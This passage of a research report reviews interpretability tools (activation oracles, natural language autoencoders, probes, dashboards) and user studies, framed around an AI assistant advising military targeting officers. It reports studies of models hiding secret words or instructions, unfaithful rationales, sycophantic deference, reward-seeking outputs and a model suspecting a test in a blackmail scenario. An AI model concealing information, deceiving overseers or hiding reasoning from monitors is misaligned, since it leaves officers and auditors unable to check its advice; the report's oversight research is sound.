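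*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought* uses graphs more directly to check rationales. It builds compact graphs for individual sentences of the written reasoning and compares the text with the internal computation. If this works reliably, assurance staff could use it to select rationales for review. But a mismatch might also come from something the graph leaves out, so staff would still need to confirm each one.

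### Changing the inside of a model

Researchers can test a graph by altering the features in it. *circuit-tracer*, an open tool for producing graphs, lets them set a feature to any value and observe how the output changes. If switching off the supposed "headquarters" feature leaves the recommendation unchanged, the graph is probably incomplete or wrong.

Activation patching works with two runs. The researcher copies part of the activations from one prompt into the model while it processes another, and measures how far the answer moves towards that of the first prompt:

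recovery = (patched result − second result) / (first result − second result)

A recovery of 1 means that the copied part accounted for the whole difference. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) applied this method to GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, using sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Copying the output of one attention head gave a recovery of 1.02.

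Munigety then trained a sparse autoencoder and found 15 features that responded strongly to particular names. The model could usually answer correctly without them, although they looked like the obvious explanation for its answers. When all 15 were removed at once, it was still correct on 98% of prompts. Removing one had some effect, lowering the model's preference for the matching name by 0.7 in log-odds, but its average lead for the right answer was 3.73. The features that responded most selectively to a name also tended to affect the answer less.

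This resembles the problem of the repeated reports, because the model's activations may carry the same information in several places, so removing one copy changes little. An analyst could therefore be wrong to treat a "headquarters" feature as the cause of the recommendation, just as they could be wrong to treat information that a probe reads accurately as the cause. Rewording the prompt can mislead the analyst further. When Munigety reworded the prompts, the features still responded in much the same way but influenced the answer far less.

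### What an officer could use

The result of removing a report can fit on one line: "Without the informant's statement, the assistant is undecided. Read that report first." With four reports, the extra runs can happen in parallel and add little delay. In the worked example, this line would give the officer a better place to start reading than the rationale does, though it can't replace the rationale's argument about the building.

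The display should also show how the recommendation changes when all reports that share a source are removed together. Otherwise, low scores for an informant's statement and its copy could wrongly reassure the officer. Intelligence staff may have to define these groups, since a summary often doesn't name its sources. ContextCite could highlight individual sentences in longer files, but only experiments with users can show whether this improves their decisions.

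Features and graphs are tools for specialists. Laboratories have started to use them in audits, and an investigator with several weeks could use a graph to identify what in the informant's statement may have influenced the model. But it would usually be quicker to delete or reword the statement one sentence at a time and rerun the assistant. An investigator who only wants to know whether the old map mattered doesn't need a graph.

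## Experiments with tools that describe a model's internal state in words

Activation verbalisers produce sentences instead of scores or graphs, so they come closer than any other interpretability tool to replacing the rationale on an operator's screen. The two main kinds are activation oracles, which answer questions about an activation, and natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation without needing a question.

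### Asking questions about an activation

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, took copies of four language models and trained each copy to accept activations as part of its prompt. To question the command-post assistant, a tester would run it on the four reports and save its activations at one layer. The tester would then write a prompt for the oracle with a placeholder for each saved activation, followed by a question such as "Does the model treat the map as out of date?" As the oracle processes the prompt, software adds each saved activation, v, to the oracle's own activation at that placeholder, r:

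new activation = r + ‖r‖ × v / ‖v‖

The double bars mean the length of a list of numbers pictured as an arrow. The formula rescales v to the length of r without changing v's direction, so activations from any layer arrive with the same strength.

The training set had about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about instructions given to a model, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest required the oracle to predict the words just before or after an activation.

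The researchers tested the oracles on models that concealed information. Some gave hints about a word but had learned never to write it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier inspection method. On models that followed a concealed instruction, the oracle scored 59% and the earlier method 52%. The secret words appeared nowhere in the prompts, so the oracles recovered information that a transcript doesn't contain, and Denamganaï argues that this is where an internal tool can help. However, on one of the three kinds of secret, the oracles did worse than a method that needs no access to the internals and has the model continue a message that begins "The secret is".

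Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often guess wrongly. Training didn't teach the oracles to express doubt, so they answer even when the activation contains little relevant information.

### Answers that repeat nearby text

Released oracles did much worse on questions closer to those an operator might ask. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that many answers were too vague to be wrong, and that the oracles confidently invented details when pushed to be specific. Even correct answers can mislead. Oracles are trained mostly to predict nearby words, so they can reconstruct the text around an activation and paraphrase it, a shortcut called text inversion. Given an activation saved just after "the map marks an army headquarters", an oracle might answer "The model is considering a military headquarters", which is true but only repeats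 what the officer could have read in the report.

The researchers therefore designed three tasks in which the nearby text doesn't reveal the answer, and the oracles scored at or near chance on all of them. When asked what answer a model was about to give to an arithmetic problem, the oracle produced the same few numbers regardless of the problem. It failed to identify what was missing from an incomplete logic puzzle. It also couldn't reliably tell when a model had changed its answer to please a user and then written reasons that never mentioned the user. This last task is the hint test again, and an oracle that failed it would be little help in detecting when an assistant had deferred to a colonel.

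Some of that failure came from the scoring. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) found that the oracles tended to answer "No" to everything. On a similar task about pleasing the user, an oracle was right only 50% of the time, but the probability it gave to "Yes" separated the cases fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.83. A tester who reads the probabilities can recover information that an officer reading only the oracle's answer would miss, but the tester is then using the oracle as a probe, and it takes more compute than an ordinary one.

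Bauer and colleagues also improved the training. The new training questions are about what a model will write later in its reasoning, which is hard to predict from the text so far. The oracle now receives activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one. Its score on their benchmark, where zero is chance, rose from 0.244 to 0.435, and its answers became less vague. They still call the gains in capability marginal. The improved oracles often invent details, and in many settings a person can learn the same thing by reading the chain of thought.

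### How much to trust a single answer

An oracle that is often wrong could still be useful if its output indicated which answers to ignore. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested this on four oracles, using 20 secret words. The oracles were right 17% to 65% of the time. Asking them for a confidence score from 0 to 100 gave no useful information, and one oracle's scores were higher on average when it was wrong. In one pair of examples, it gave a confidence score of 100 for both a right answer and a wrong one.

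Repeating the question worked better. The researchers sampled 20 answers and used the share that agreed as the measure of confidence. In the same pair of examples, agreement was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. Bauer and colleagues used a similar filter, which keeps an answer only if at least eight of ten samples agree. The filter raised accuracy from 46.6% of all answers to 94.3% of the answers it kept, but it kept answers to only 19.4% of the questions. Assurance staff might accept that, but an officer with one building to consider would usually get no answer.

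When the possible answers are known, Torrielli and colleagues recommend having the oracle score each one. This more than doubled accuracy in the best case and separated right from wrong answers better than any other method. Scoring would suit the question "Which of these four reports does the recommendation depend on?" But the experiments concerned secret words that researchers had trained into a model, and nobody has shown that an oracle can rank evidence in this way. Small technical choices also greatly affect accuracy. One oracle was right 41% of the time with activations from three-quarters of the way through the model, but 6% of the time with activations from halfway.

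### When there is no clean model to learn from

Researchers trained the early oracles using an ordinary model and then used them to inspect altered copies of it. A headquarters may have only the vendor's finished model, so its oracle would have to be trained using the same model it is meant to inspect.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) tested oracles on copies of Qwen3-8B that gave clues about a hidden word. An oracle trained on the original model named the word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on copies hiding a different word did so 71% of the time, and those trained on a copy hiding the same word only 35%. Probes could still read the word from activations inside the failing oracles, so the information was present in the oracles but missing from their answers. Plausibly, the oracles learned to ignore the word because it left a trace in every training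 example but seldom helped with the answer.

These figures come from the copies that showed the effect most clearly. When the copies had learned to refuse questions about the word, all the oracles did worse and the gaps between them were smaller. The experiment also used only one small model and five words. Still, it suggests a risk for assurance staff, because an oracle trained on a vendor's model may be especially likely to miss a fault that affects everything the model does.

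### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

Oracles need training questions with known answers, but researchers rarely know what an activation contains. Natural language autoencoders don't need known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) presents Anthropic's version.

Both halves of the tool start as copies of the model under inspection. The verbaliser describes an activation, h, and the reconstructor uses only that description to calculate a rebuilt activation, ĥ. Training adjusts both to reduce the average squared distance between the two:

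loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers report their results as the share of variance explained, which compares the loss with the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

share explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder reduced it to 0.15, the share of the variation recovered would be 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7. Anthropic's autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. The rebuilt activation lacks the rest of the variation, which could include a weak influence such as the old map.

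The loss doesn't require the description to be readable, and in early experiments some verbalisers drifted into garbled text while their reconstructions improved. The team therefore begins by training both halves on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which is prompted to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. The researchers acknowledge that this prompt is leading and introduces unknown biases. So the verbaliser first learns to write what another model considers a likely account of a model's thoughts, and later training ties the text more closely to real activations.

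An advantage of the autoencoder over an oracle is that nobody has to think of a question. When an officer asks an oracle whether the assistant relied on the map, the question suggests an answer, so the word "map" is somewhat better evidence when it appears in a description that nobody prompted.

### Editing a description to change behaviour

One way to test a description is to alter it and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with the couplet in which Claude had planned the rhyme "rabbit". They edited the description, replacing references to a rabbit, habit and carrots with references to a mouse, house and cheese. The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into activations, and the researchers added the difference to Claude's activation at the end of the first line. When the added difference was large enough, "rabbit"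 disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. In Claude Opus 4.6, replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect. The team suggests that the plan may be spread over several tokens, may matter more at another layer, or may be lost in the reconstruction.

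Adding a mouse to the description might also have made the word "mouse" more likely without affecting any plan. A second experiment addresses this objection. A user asked for an odd number, while the system's instructions showed that even numbers earned a reward, and Claude almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and applied the difference in the same way. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. The behaviour was fragile, and the team couldn't reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

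These experiments show that some of a description's content corresponds to something the model uses. They don't establish this for every sentence, because the researchers chose passages that already seemed important and edited every mention of the idea at once. For the command post, a comparable test would change "old map" to "current map" throughout a description and check whether the recommendation became more likely. This test would have to be run in a laboratory with full access to the model.

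The team also tested whether the descriptions changed when they made test scenarios more realistic, which should make a model less likely to suspect a test. The descriptions mentioned tests less often or equally often in all 11 cases. But in a blackmail scenario, Claude sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, while descriptions taken at 50 random points in its response often didn't mention this. Even descriptions taken right beside the written suspicion didn't mention it. So when something is missing from the descriptions, that is only weak evidence that it is missing from the model.

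### True themes and false details

Verbalisers often make things up. In Anthropic's tests, the rate of false claims about the input stayed roughly flat through training. This was disappointing, because deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction of the model's internal state more than deleting false ones did, so training should have favoured descriptions with fewer false claims.

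In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) split descriptions into single claims and had a language model check each against the source text. In the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models, the text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims. When they trained three autoencoders themselves, false claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. Unsupported material rose by at most 11 percentage points, though, so most of it must have been there before reconstruction training began.

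Despite those percentages, the same descriptions carried a lot of information. A reader model that saw only a description could pick the passage's true continuation out of ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. It also answered questions about properties such as topic and tense with 79% to 86% accuracy. The measure could also count some correct claims as confabulations, such as a report of a plan that the model had not yet written down, because it treats any claim that the source text doesn't state or imply as unsupported.

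One source passage gave a singer's stage name, Jonn Hart, and his real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text was about somebody's real name, but gave the name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw the same pattern with a text about Korean historical records, where the description named a source that the text never mentioned. They found that claims about themes were more often true than claims about names or quotations. The loss helps explain this, because a wrong theme would probably make the reconstruction much less accurate, while a wrong surname would have little effect and may even help if it makes the description sound like the right sort of passage.

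The team also compared descriptions from ten neighbouring tokens and found that claims that recurred were more likely to be true. Neighbouring activations share much of their content, but the verbaliser generates each description separately, so an invented detail is less likely to recur. Checking for repetition is less effective against mistakes the verbaliser tends to make every time, such as describing any marked building on a military map as a headquarters.

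In the command post, these rules would favour "military site on a map" over "army headquarters, 1998 survey". The officer already knows that the case concerns a possible military site, so the details that would change a decision are the year and the type of building.

An experiment by Zhang and Turner, which Denamganaï summarises, gives further evidence that reconstruction doesn't select for truth. They started one autoencoder on deliberately implausible descriptions. After training, it explained almost as much variance as a normal one (0.68 against 0.70), but a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the normal one's. Very different descriptions can therefore allow about equally accurate reconstruction.

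Lek and colleagues trace part of the difficulty to how training scores a guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The description "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but the reconstructor has to choose a single direction, and its expected squared error is 2 with or without the description. Training therefore gives the verbaliser no credit for a true and useful statement. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help to remove the noise. If the noisy copy points north-east, "east or west" settles the matter. The new method kept most of the usefulness and reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims:

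| Model described | Anthropic's released autoencoder | Same method, retrained | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Even the best figure means that three claims in five lack support in the text. No headquarters would accept that from a junior analyst.

### One changed word

Denamganaï tested how well one released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B separates true accounts of an activation from false ones, using 40 conversations. The autoencoder's reconstructor turned each candidate account into an activation, and the test selected the account whose activation was closest in angle to the real one. This setup should favour the tool, because the reconstructor was trained alongside the verbaliser and the comparison used the real activation, which no human reader could see.

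Each conversation's own description was compared with descriptions of eight other conversations and won all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then had another model write altered versions that changed one claim but kept nearly all the wording. For instance, one version described a user's question about trademark rules as a question about copyright. Against these versions, the original won only 60.2% of the time over 35 conversations (95% interval 47% to 73%), compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

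Changing one claim increased the reconstruction's error by an average of 0.06 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, and substituting a different conversation's description increased it by almost 24 degrees. The reconstructor was therefore more sensitive to light rewording than to a single false claim. Denamganaï also considered whether the two halves had developed a private code that only looked like English, but this is unlikely to explain the result because rewrites by an outside model typically did little damage.

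The experiment covers only one autoencoder, for a model with 7 billion parameters, and only one position near the end of each conversation. The false claims were all about the conversation itself, which a reader could check without any tool, so the result doesn't show how the tool handles claims about plans or reasons.

A more serious weakness is the assumption that the verbaliser's original description was true. Lek and colleagues tested what appears to be the same released autoencoder and found that the text contradicted or did not support 93% of its claims. Many of the rival descriptions may therefore have replaced one false claim with another, in which case even a good judge would score near 50%. The 60.2% score is thus poor evidence of how well the reconstructor can recognise the truth. This does not make the tool more reliable, since the alternative explanation for the score is that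 most of the "true" descriptions weren't true. Either way, an officer shouldn't rely on a description to distinguish a headquarters from a hospital.

A small trained probe on the reconstructor's output may be a better way to read the same signal than the plain angle. In a side experiment, the probe scored 0.90 at distinguishing original descriptions from superficially altered ones, compared with 0.53 for the angle. Denamganaï hasn't yet tried the probe on the one-claim rivals.

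### Predicting what would change an answer

An operator would naturally judge a description by whether it helps predict what the assistant would do if the evidence changed. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran this test on behaviour nobody had planted. An AI investigator looked for surprising responses to ordinary prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short code snippet in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

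The researchers then gave a predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, the transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some runs, the predictor could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or the labelled features of a sparse autoencoder. None of the tools helped over 1,294 proposed edits to Gemma's prompts. They changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the settings, and every margin of error included zero. Predictors from OpenAI and Google gave the same overall result.

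The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's output stated the causal link in 0.6% of cases. In the command post, the description would mention a map and a headquarters, but the officer would have to guess whether the assistant had inferred one from the other.

This result is the most direct evidence so far against replacing the rationale on an operator's screen with a verbaliser. Mayne and colleagues found that self-generated rationales did help predictors. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because predictors in the newer experiment already had the full transcript, including anything the model had written about its reasons. But a replacement would have to do what the rationale does, and in this test the verbaliser gave predictors no help beyond the transcript.

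The result has limits. The tools could only read activations, because a predictor that could alter the prompt would have run the experiment and found the answer. Editing a prompt could also establish what caused the behaviours, and a verbaliser is least necessary in such cases. A full investigation cost only one or two dollars in fees for the investigating model, so for questions about the four reports, rerunning the assistant is cheap and more reliable.

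Anthropic recommends autoencoders mainly for suggesting hypotheses, which other methods can then test. *Would this change your answer?* casts some doubt on that use too. In its experiment, two older Claude models read descriptions of four puzzling behaviours that Anthropic had investigated with its autoencoder. The descriptions left out the cause, but both models named it within their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Guessing is easier from a good description, but an investigator should at least try it before using a verbaliser.

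### Finding what a supplier has added

The tools do better on models with implanted secrets, because a secret word stands out in a description if nothing in the prompt explains it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalisers, without retraining, to 12 models altered to conceal a word. The word appeared in the descriptions at 14% to 27% of token positions, so an auditor who reads the descriptions at many positions would have a good chance of noticing it.

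Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's and described only the difference. This revealed the secret word for most of the models. Further training on such differences improved results on models not included in that training.

Armed forces could use this to check what a contractor's additional training had changed, or whether somebody had tampered with an open-weight model, but they would need both the original and the altered model. A hidden word is also much simpler than a habit such as trusting old maps. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) instead proposes training the inspected model so that its activations are easier to decode, which is an option where the purchaser has influence over training. The paper also evaluates each claim in a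 description separately. This is a sensible standard for any purchaser, because a description can be mostly right but wrong about the one fact that matters.

### A second account to check

Verbalisers avoid part of the problem with rationales. The assistant doesn't write the description, and the training described here doesn't reward the verbaliser for pleasing an officer or defending a recommendation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder might report honestly on a model that would lie about itself, because training rewards the autoencoder for capturing what the activation contains.

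These tools also make the officer rely on a second language model, which has its own failings, including any background assumptions it shares with the assistant. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that when researchers asked oracles about subjects that Chinese models censor, the oracles answered mostly from their own knowledge. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that autoencoders bring back the problem they were meant to solve, because people must again take text that training has matched to a process as a report on that process. The officer is worse off in one respect, because a rationale makes claims about the building and cites reports that anyone can open, while there is no document to check a claim about an activation against.

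The descriptions would also be too long to read in full. An autoencoder produces up to about 500 tokens for each activation. Four reports totalling 2,000 words come to roughly 2,700 tokens, so describing the activation at every token could produce about 1.3 million tokens, the length of several long novels. Someone would have to choose a few positions, and might miss the important one, or have another language model summarise all the descriptions, which would add a third account.

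Assurance staff can manage these problems better than an operator can. They can sample the same activation repeatedly, look for claims that recur, and include cases where they already know the answer. They can also run the verbaliser with no activation, or with one from an unrelated case, to see how much of its account comes from general knowledge. If "old map" keeps appearing when the prompt gives it little prominence, they have a reason to remove the map and rerun the assistant. They can then base their verdict on the rerun, so the description only has to suggest what to test.

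## Experiments with soldiers and other people who receive explanations

An accurate reading of a model's internals helps an operator only if it leads to better decisions, and testing that requires experiments on people. Several experiments have measured how soldiers respond to advice from AI, and others have measured how written explanations affect civilians' judgment. A few have shown ordinary users readings from a model's activations. No published study appears to have shown such readings to military operators.

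### A replica of a targeting system

The largest of the military studies is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky. They replicated the interface and functions of a real targeting system for two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants decided whether to approve strikes, using intelligence from either the AI system or human intelligence officers.

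*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human officers than from a machine, especially if the expected collateral damage was high. Psychologists call this reluctance to use a machine's advice algorithm aversion. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, a tendency to rely on a machine more than it deserves, although legal and ethical writing on AI targeting often assumes it.

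Adding what the researchers call "explainable AI" features removed the gap. Citing the paper's figures, a commenter on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) described these features as three points of source data beside each strike scenario. By that account, participants saw evidence about the target and nothing from the model's internals. The equivalent for the command post would be a panel with extracts from the intercept, the video and the informant's statement. An officer could judge whether the extracts support the listing, but couldn't tell from them that the assistant had relied on the old map.

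According to the abstract, the features also led to "more thoughtful evaluations", but the main reported outcome is willingness to approve a strike, which measures acceptance. Suppose that officers approve 60 of 100 AI recommendations without the source data and 70 with it. The panel has helped if the extra ten are sound and made things worse if they rest on a deceptive intercept, but the approval rate is the same either way. The reader's comment also indicates that only the second experiment included the source data, so differences between the two groups of participants may account for part of the change.

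### Cadets identifying aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment at West Point, the US Army's academy, using a task that had right answers. The 236 cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. A human analyst or an AI then offered an identification without an explanation, which was right or wrong at random, and the cadets could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 young, university-educated members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

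In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and members of the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). Those totals include trials in which the advice was right. In trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex and knowledge of AI. Training may explain the difference, but the groups also differed in nationality and in the year they took part.

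Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates aversion. The advice was correct in about 258 of the cadets' 516 trials, and Kahn and colleagues counted 229 of those as rejections because the cadet didn't switch answers. But the cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so in many of the 258 trials they had probably already chosen the right answer and had nothing to change.

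The researchers also varied how they described the adviser. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" and in 4.6% when told testing was still under way. It made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI. Kahn and colleagues treat the effect of the testing description as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It would be if the description predicted accuracy, but in the experiment the adviser described as well tested was wrong as often as the other. A displayed statement about a tool's testing can therefore influence trained users whether or not the tool is more accurate.

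### Labels that trainee officers ignored

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an experiment with 81 trainee officers in Australia. The trainees watched video clips as if operating a remote weapon. In the clips, a stranger approached friendly troops with either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera. Participants could shoot only if they had positively identified hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

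The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether participants made the right decision, even when they were correct. In the clearer version of one set of clips, the published coefficients imply that participants decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle but about 29% of the time when the stranger had a camera, which left plenty of room for improvement. With only 81 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

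Dobos and colleagues suggest that participants relied on what they could see for themselves, partly because the briefing had warned them that labels could be inaccurate. An officer reading four reports about a distant building cannot see it directly, so the result may not apply in a command post. It still suggests that an accurate on-screen warning can fail to change what people do.

### Why over-reliance and aversion both occur

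These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies make different comparisons. The Israeli experiments compare advice from AI with the same kind of advice from people, while the West Point study compares cadets' answers with the truth. Suppose that 20 of 100 strike recommendations are unsound. Officers approve 80 when they believe the recommendations come from an analyst and 70 when they believe they come from an AI, including 15 of the 20 unsound ones. The officers are averse to the AI by the Israeli measure, but they approve most of its bad advice.

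Experience with a system matters too. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more errors of over-reliance when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, too short for anyone to get used to good advice and stop checking it. Staff who use a targeting system for months, at the pace of the Iran campaign, might behave quite differently from volunteers seeing one for the first time. Higher stakes can have the opposite effect, as they did when the Israeli participants faced high collateral damage.

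Knowledge of AI may also play a part, though the evidence is mixed. Horowitz and Kahn had earlier found that a little knowledge of AI can make people overconfident in it and that more knowledge corrects this. In the West Point comparison, however, such knowledge didn't predict errors once the researchers accounted for each person's group.

An interpretability tool should therefore help officers tell good recommendations from bad ones, not simply raise or lower their trust in the assistant. Officers who trust it less will reject more bad recommendations, but also more good ones. The same standard should apply to written explanations.

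### What written explanations do to decisions

DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which David Gunning set up, began in 2017, before large language models were common, and ran until 2021. Its research teams built explanations for systems such as image classifiers and autonomous agents, and tested many of them on users. The aim was for people to understand a system well enough to know when to trust it. In a 2021 retrospective, Gunning and colleagues reported that users preferred systems with explanations, but that explanations improved performance only on tasks hard enough for them to help. They also reported that the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. In 2024, the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* called for armed forces to make explainability a priority again.

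Newer work from the US Army Research Laboratory tests explanations written by a language model. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, recruited 320 people online. Each participant judged whether a student would pass a course or whether a working adult earned more than a set amount. They read a table of facts about the person and a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o, made a choice, and then found out whether it was right. One group saw the predictions without explanations. The others also saw GPT-4o's reasons, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

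The reasons made no significant difference to people's accuracy or to how well their confidence matched it. They did make people follow the AI more often, and this increase was clearest with the neutral style, so a plain tone doesn't prevent it. Much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. About 30% of participants who saw only the AI's predictions were more accurate than the AI, compared with 22.5% and 23.8% in the two persuasive groups, although chance could explain that gap.

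This is weak support for keeping rationales on an operator's screen, but the task left out one of their main uses, helping operators choose which reports to open. All the facts fitted into a short table, so nobody needed help to find them.

Information about uncertainty has a better record than explanations. Marusich and colleagues summarise two earlier experiments by overlapping teams, both with conventional classifiers instead of language models. Explanations didn't improve decisions more than the prediction alone in the 2021 experiment, but information about the classifier's uncertainty did improve them in the 2024 experiment. This is likely because a model can give an explanation for every prediction, right or wrong, while a good uncertainty estimate tends to be higher for wrong predictions. Explanations do sometimes improve decisions, as they did in a mushroom-picking experiment at an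 art festival.

Among interpretability tools, a probe that predicts errors comes closest to providing this kind of information. It could help an officer in the same way, but only if it stays accurate on military material, and the experiments on probes give reason to doubt this. It may also slow the officer's decisions. In another experiment that Marusich and colleagues cite, which used reasoning questions from a law-school admission test, some warnings reduced over-reliance but made people slower to decide.

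### Errors that readers miss

An explanation could also help by exposing bad reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice errors in reasoning. They took AI models' written reasoning about moral situations, each presented with a picture and a short text, and added errors to most of it. The errors were missing necessary steps, contradictions and invented details. Each of 800 participants judged one example.

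| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Average trust, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Some of the 39.4% of participants who reported an error in the reasoning with a missing step were probably guessing, because 15.5% reported an error where the researchers had planted none. Asking participants whether the reasoning contained an error may also have made them more alert than they would be at work. Those who agreed with the model's verdict were less likely to report a problem. Missing steps were the most common error in the reasoning that models produced without interference. AI models also had trouble detecting missing steps when Park and colleagues gave them the same task, so a second language model might not be a reliable check.

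The omission in the command-post rationale would be harder to catch than any of these. Park and colleagues removed steps that the argument needed, and readers could check what remained against the picture and the text. The rationale about the intercept and the video is a complete argument even with the omission. This is the strongest reason for adding a removal test to the operator's screen, since the test could expose an omission that readers can't find themselves.

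Confident phrases such as "without doubt" cut the odds that a participant would report an error by about 39%, with little change in trust or agreement. Assurance staff could look for such wording before a system enters service. *LLM Forensic Evaluation* (Nias, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework in which people review a model's outputs afterwards and rate how easy they are to interpret and how uncertain they seem. Reviewers could compare those ratings with how often the outputs were right.

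### Dashboards that display a model's internals

In their review of interpretability research, Sharkey and colleagues suggest that a dashboard could warn users when safety-related features become active. The best-known prototype is TalkTuner, which Chen, Wu and colleagues tested on 19 people in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). As a user chatted with Llama 2, probes estimated the user's age, gender, education and social class from the model's activations. A panel beside the chat showed these estimates as percentages, and users could change a value to see how the answer changed.

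After six exchanges, the panel's readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Several participants said that the panel made the chatbot more transparent, and nearly half identified biased answers. One participant asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, set the social class to "low", and got an eight-day trip. Much of this insight came from the controls, which let users run small experiments on the model, similar to a removal test.

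Participants trusted the chatbot more when its inferences about them were correct, which they could easily judge because they knew their own age and gender. An officer who reads that the assistant treats the map as current has no comparable way to check. The panel could also accurately show what the model had inferred about a person when that inference was wrong. For example, it classed one man as a woman, and the chatbot was indeed suggesting dresses.

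Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the dashboard improved decisions, and later studies have had mixed results. *Neural Transparency* (2025) used a chatbot's activations to chart the traits that users' instructions were likely to produce in it. The 80 participants could revise their instructions. Those who had the chart tried an average of 1.64 versions, compared with 1.58 for those who didn't, so the chart didn't lead to noticeably more revision.

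The most encouraging result comes from Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*. They tracked six traits in Llama 3.1 8B, including toxicity and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. For sycophancy, they averaged the model's activations over sycophantic replies and over honest ones, and subtracted the second average from the first to get a direction, v. The display then used the activation at the last token of the user's message, a, to calculate a score:

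s = (a·v) / ‖v‖²

The score expresses how far a extends along v, as a multiple of v's length. It is ready before the model begins its reply.

In one study, 246 participants read a chatbot's instructions, predicted how it would behave, talked to it, and then rated its behaviour. Some had no chart, some had a fixed chart, and some had a chart that changed after each message. Both charts improved people's judgments and reduced overconfidence. The effect size was 0.36 standard deviations, which would put the average participant with a chart ahead of about 64% of those without one. The changing chart did better than the fixed one. A similar display might alert an officer that the assistant had begun to defer to a colonel during a long planning session.

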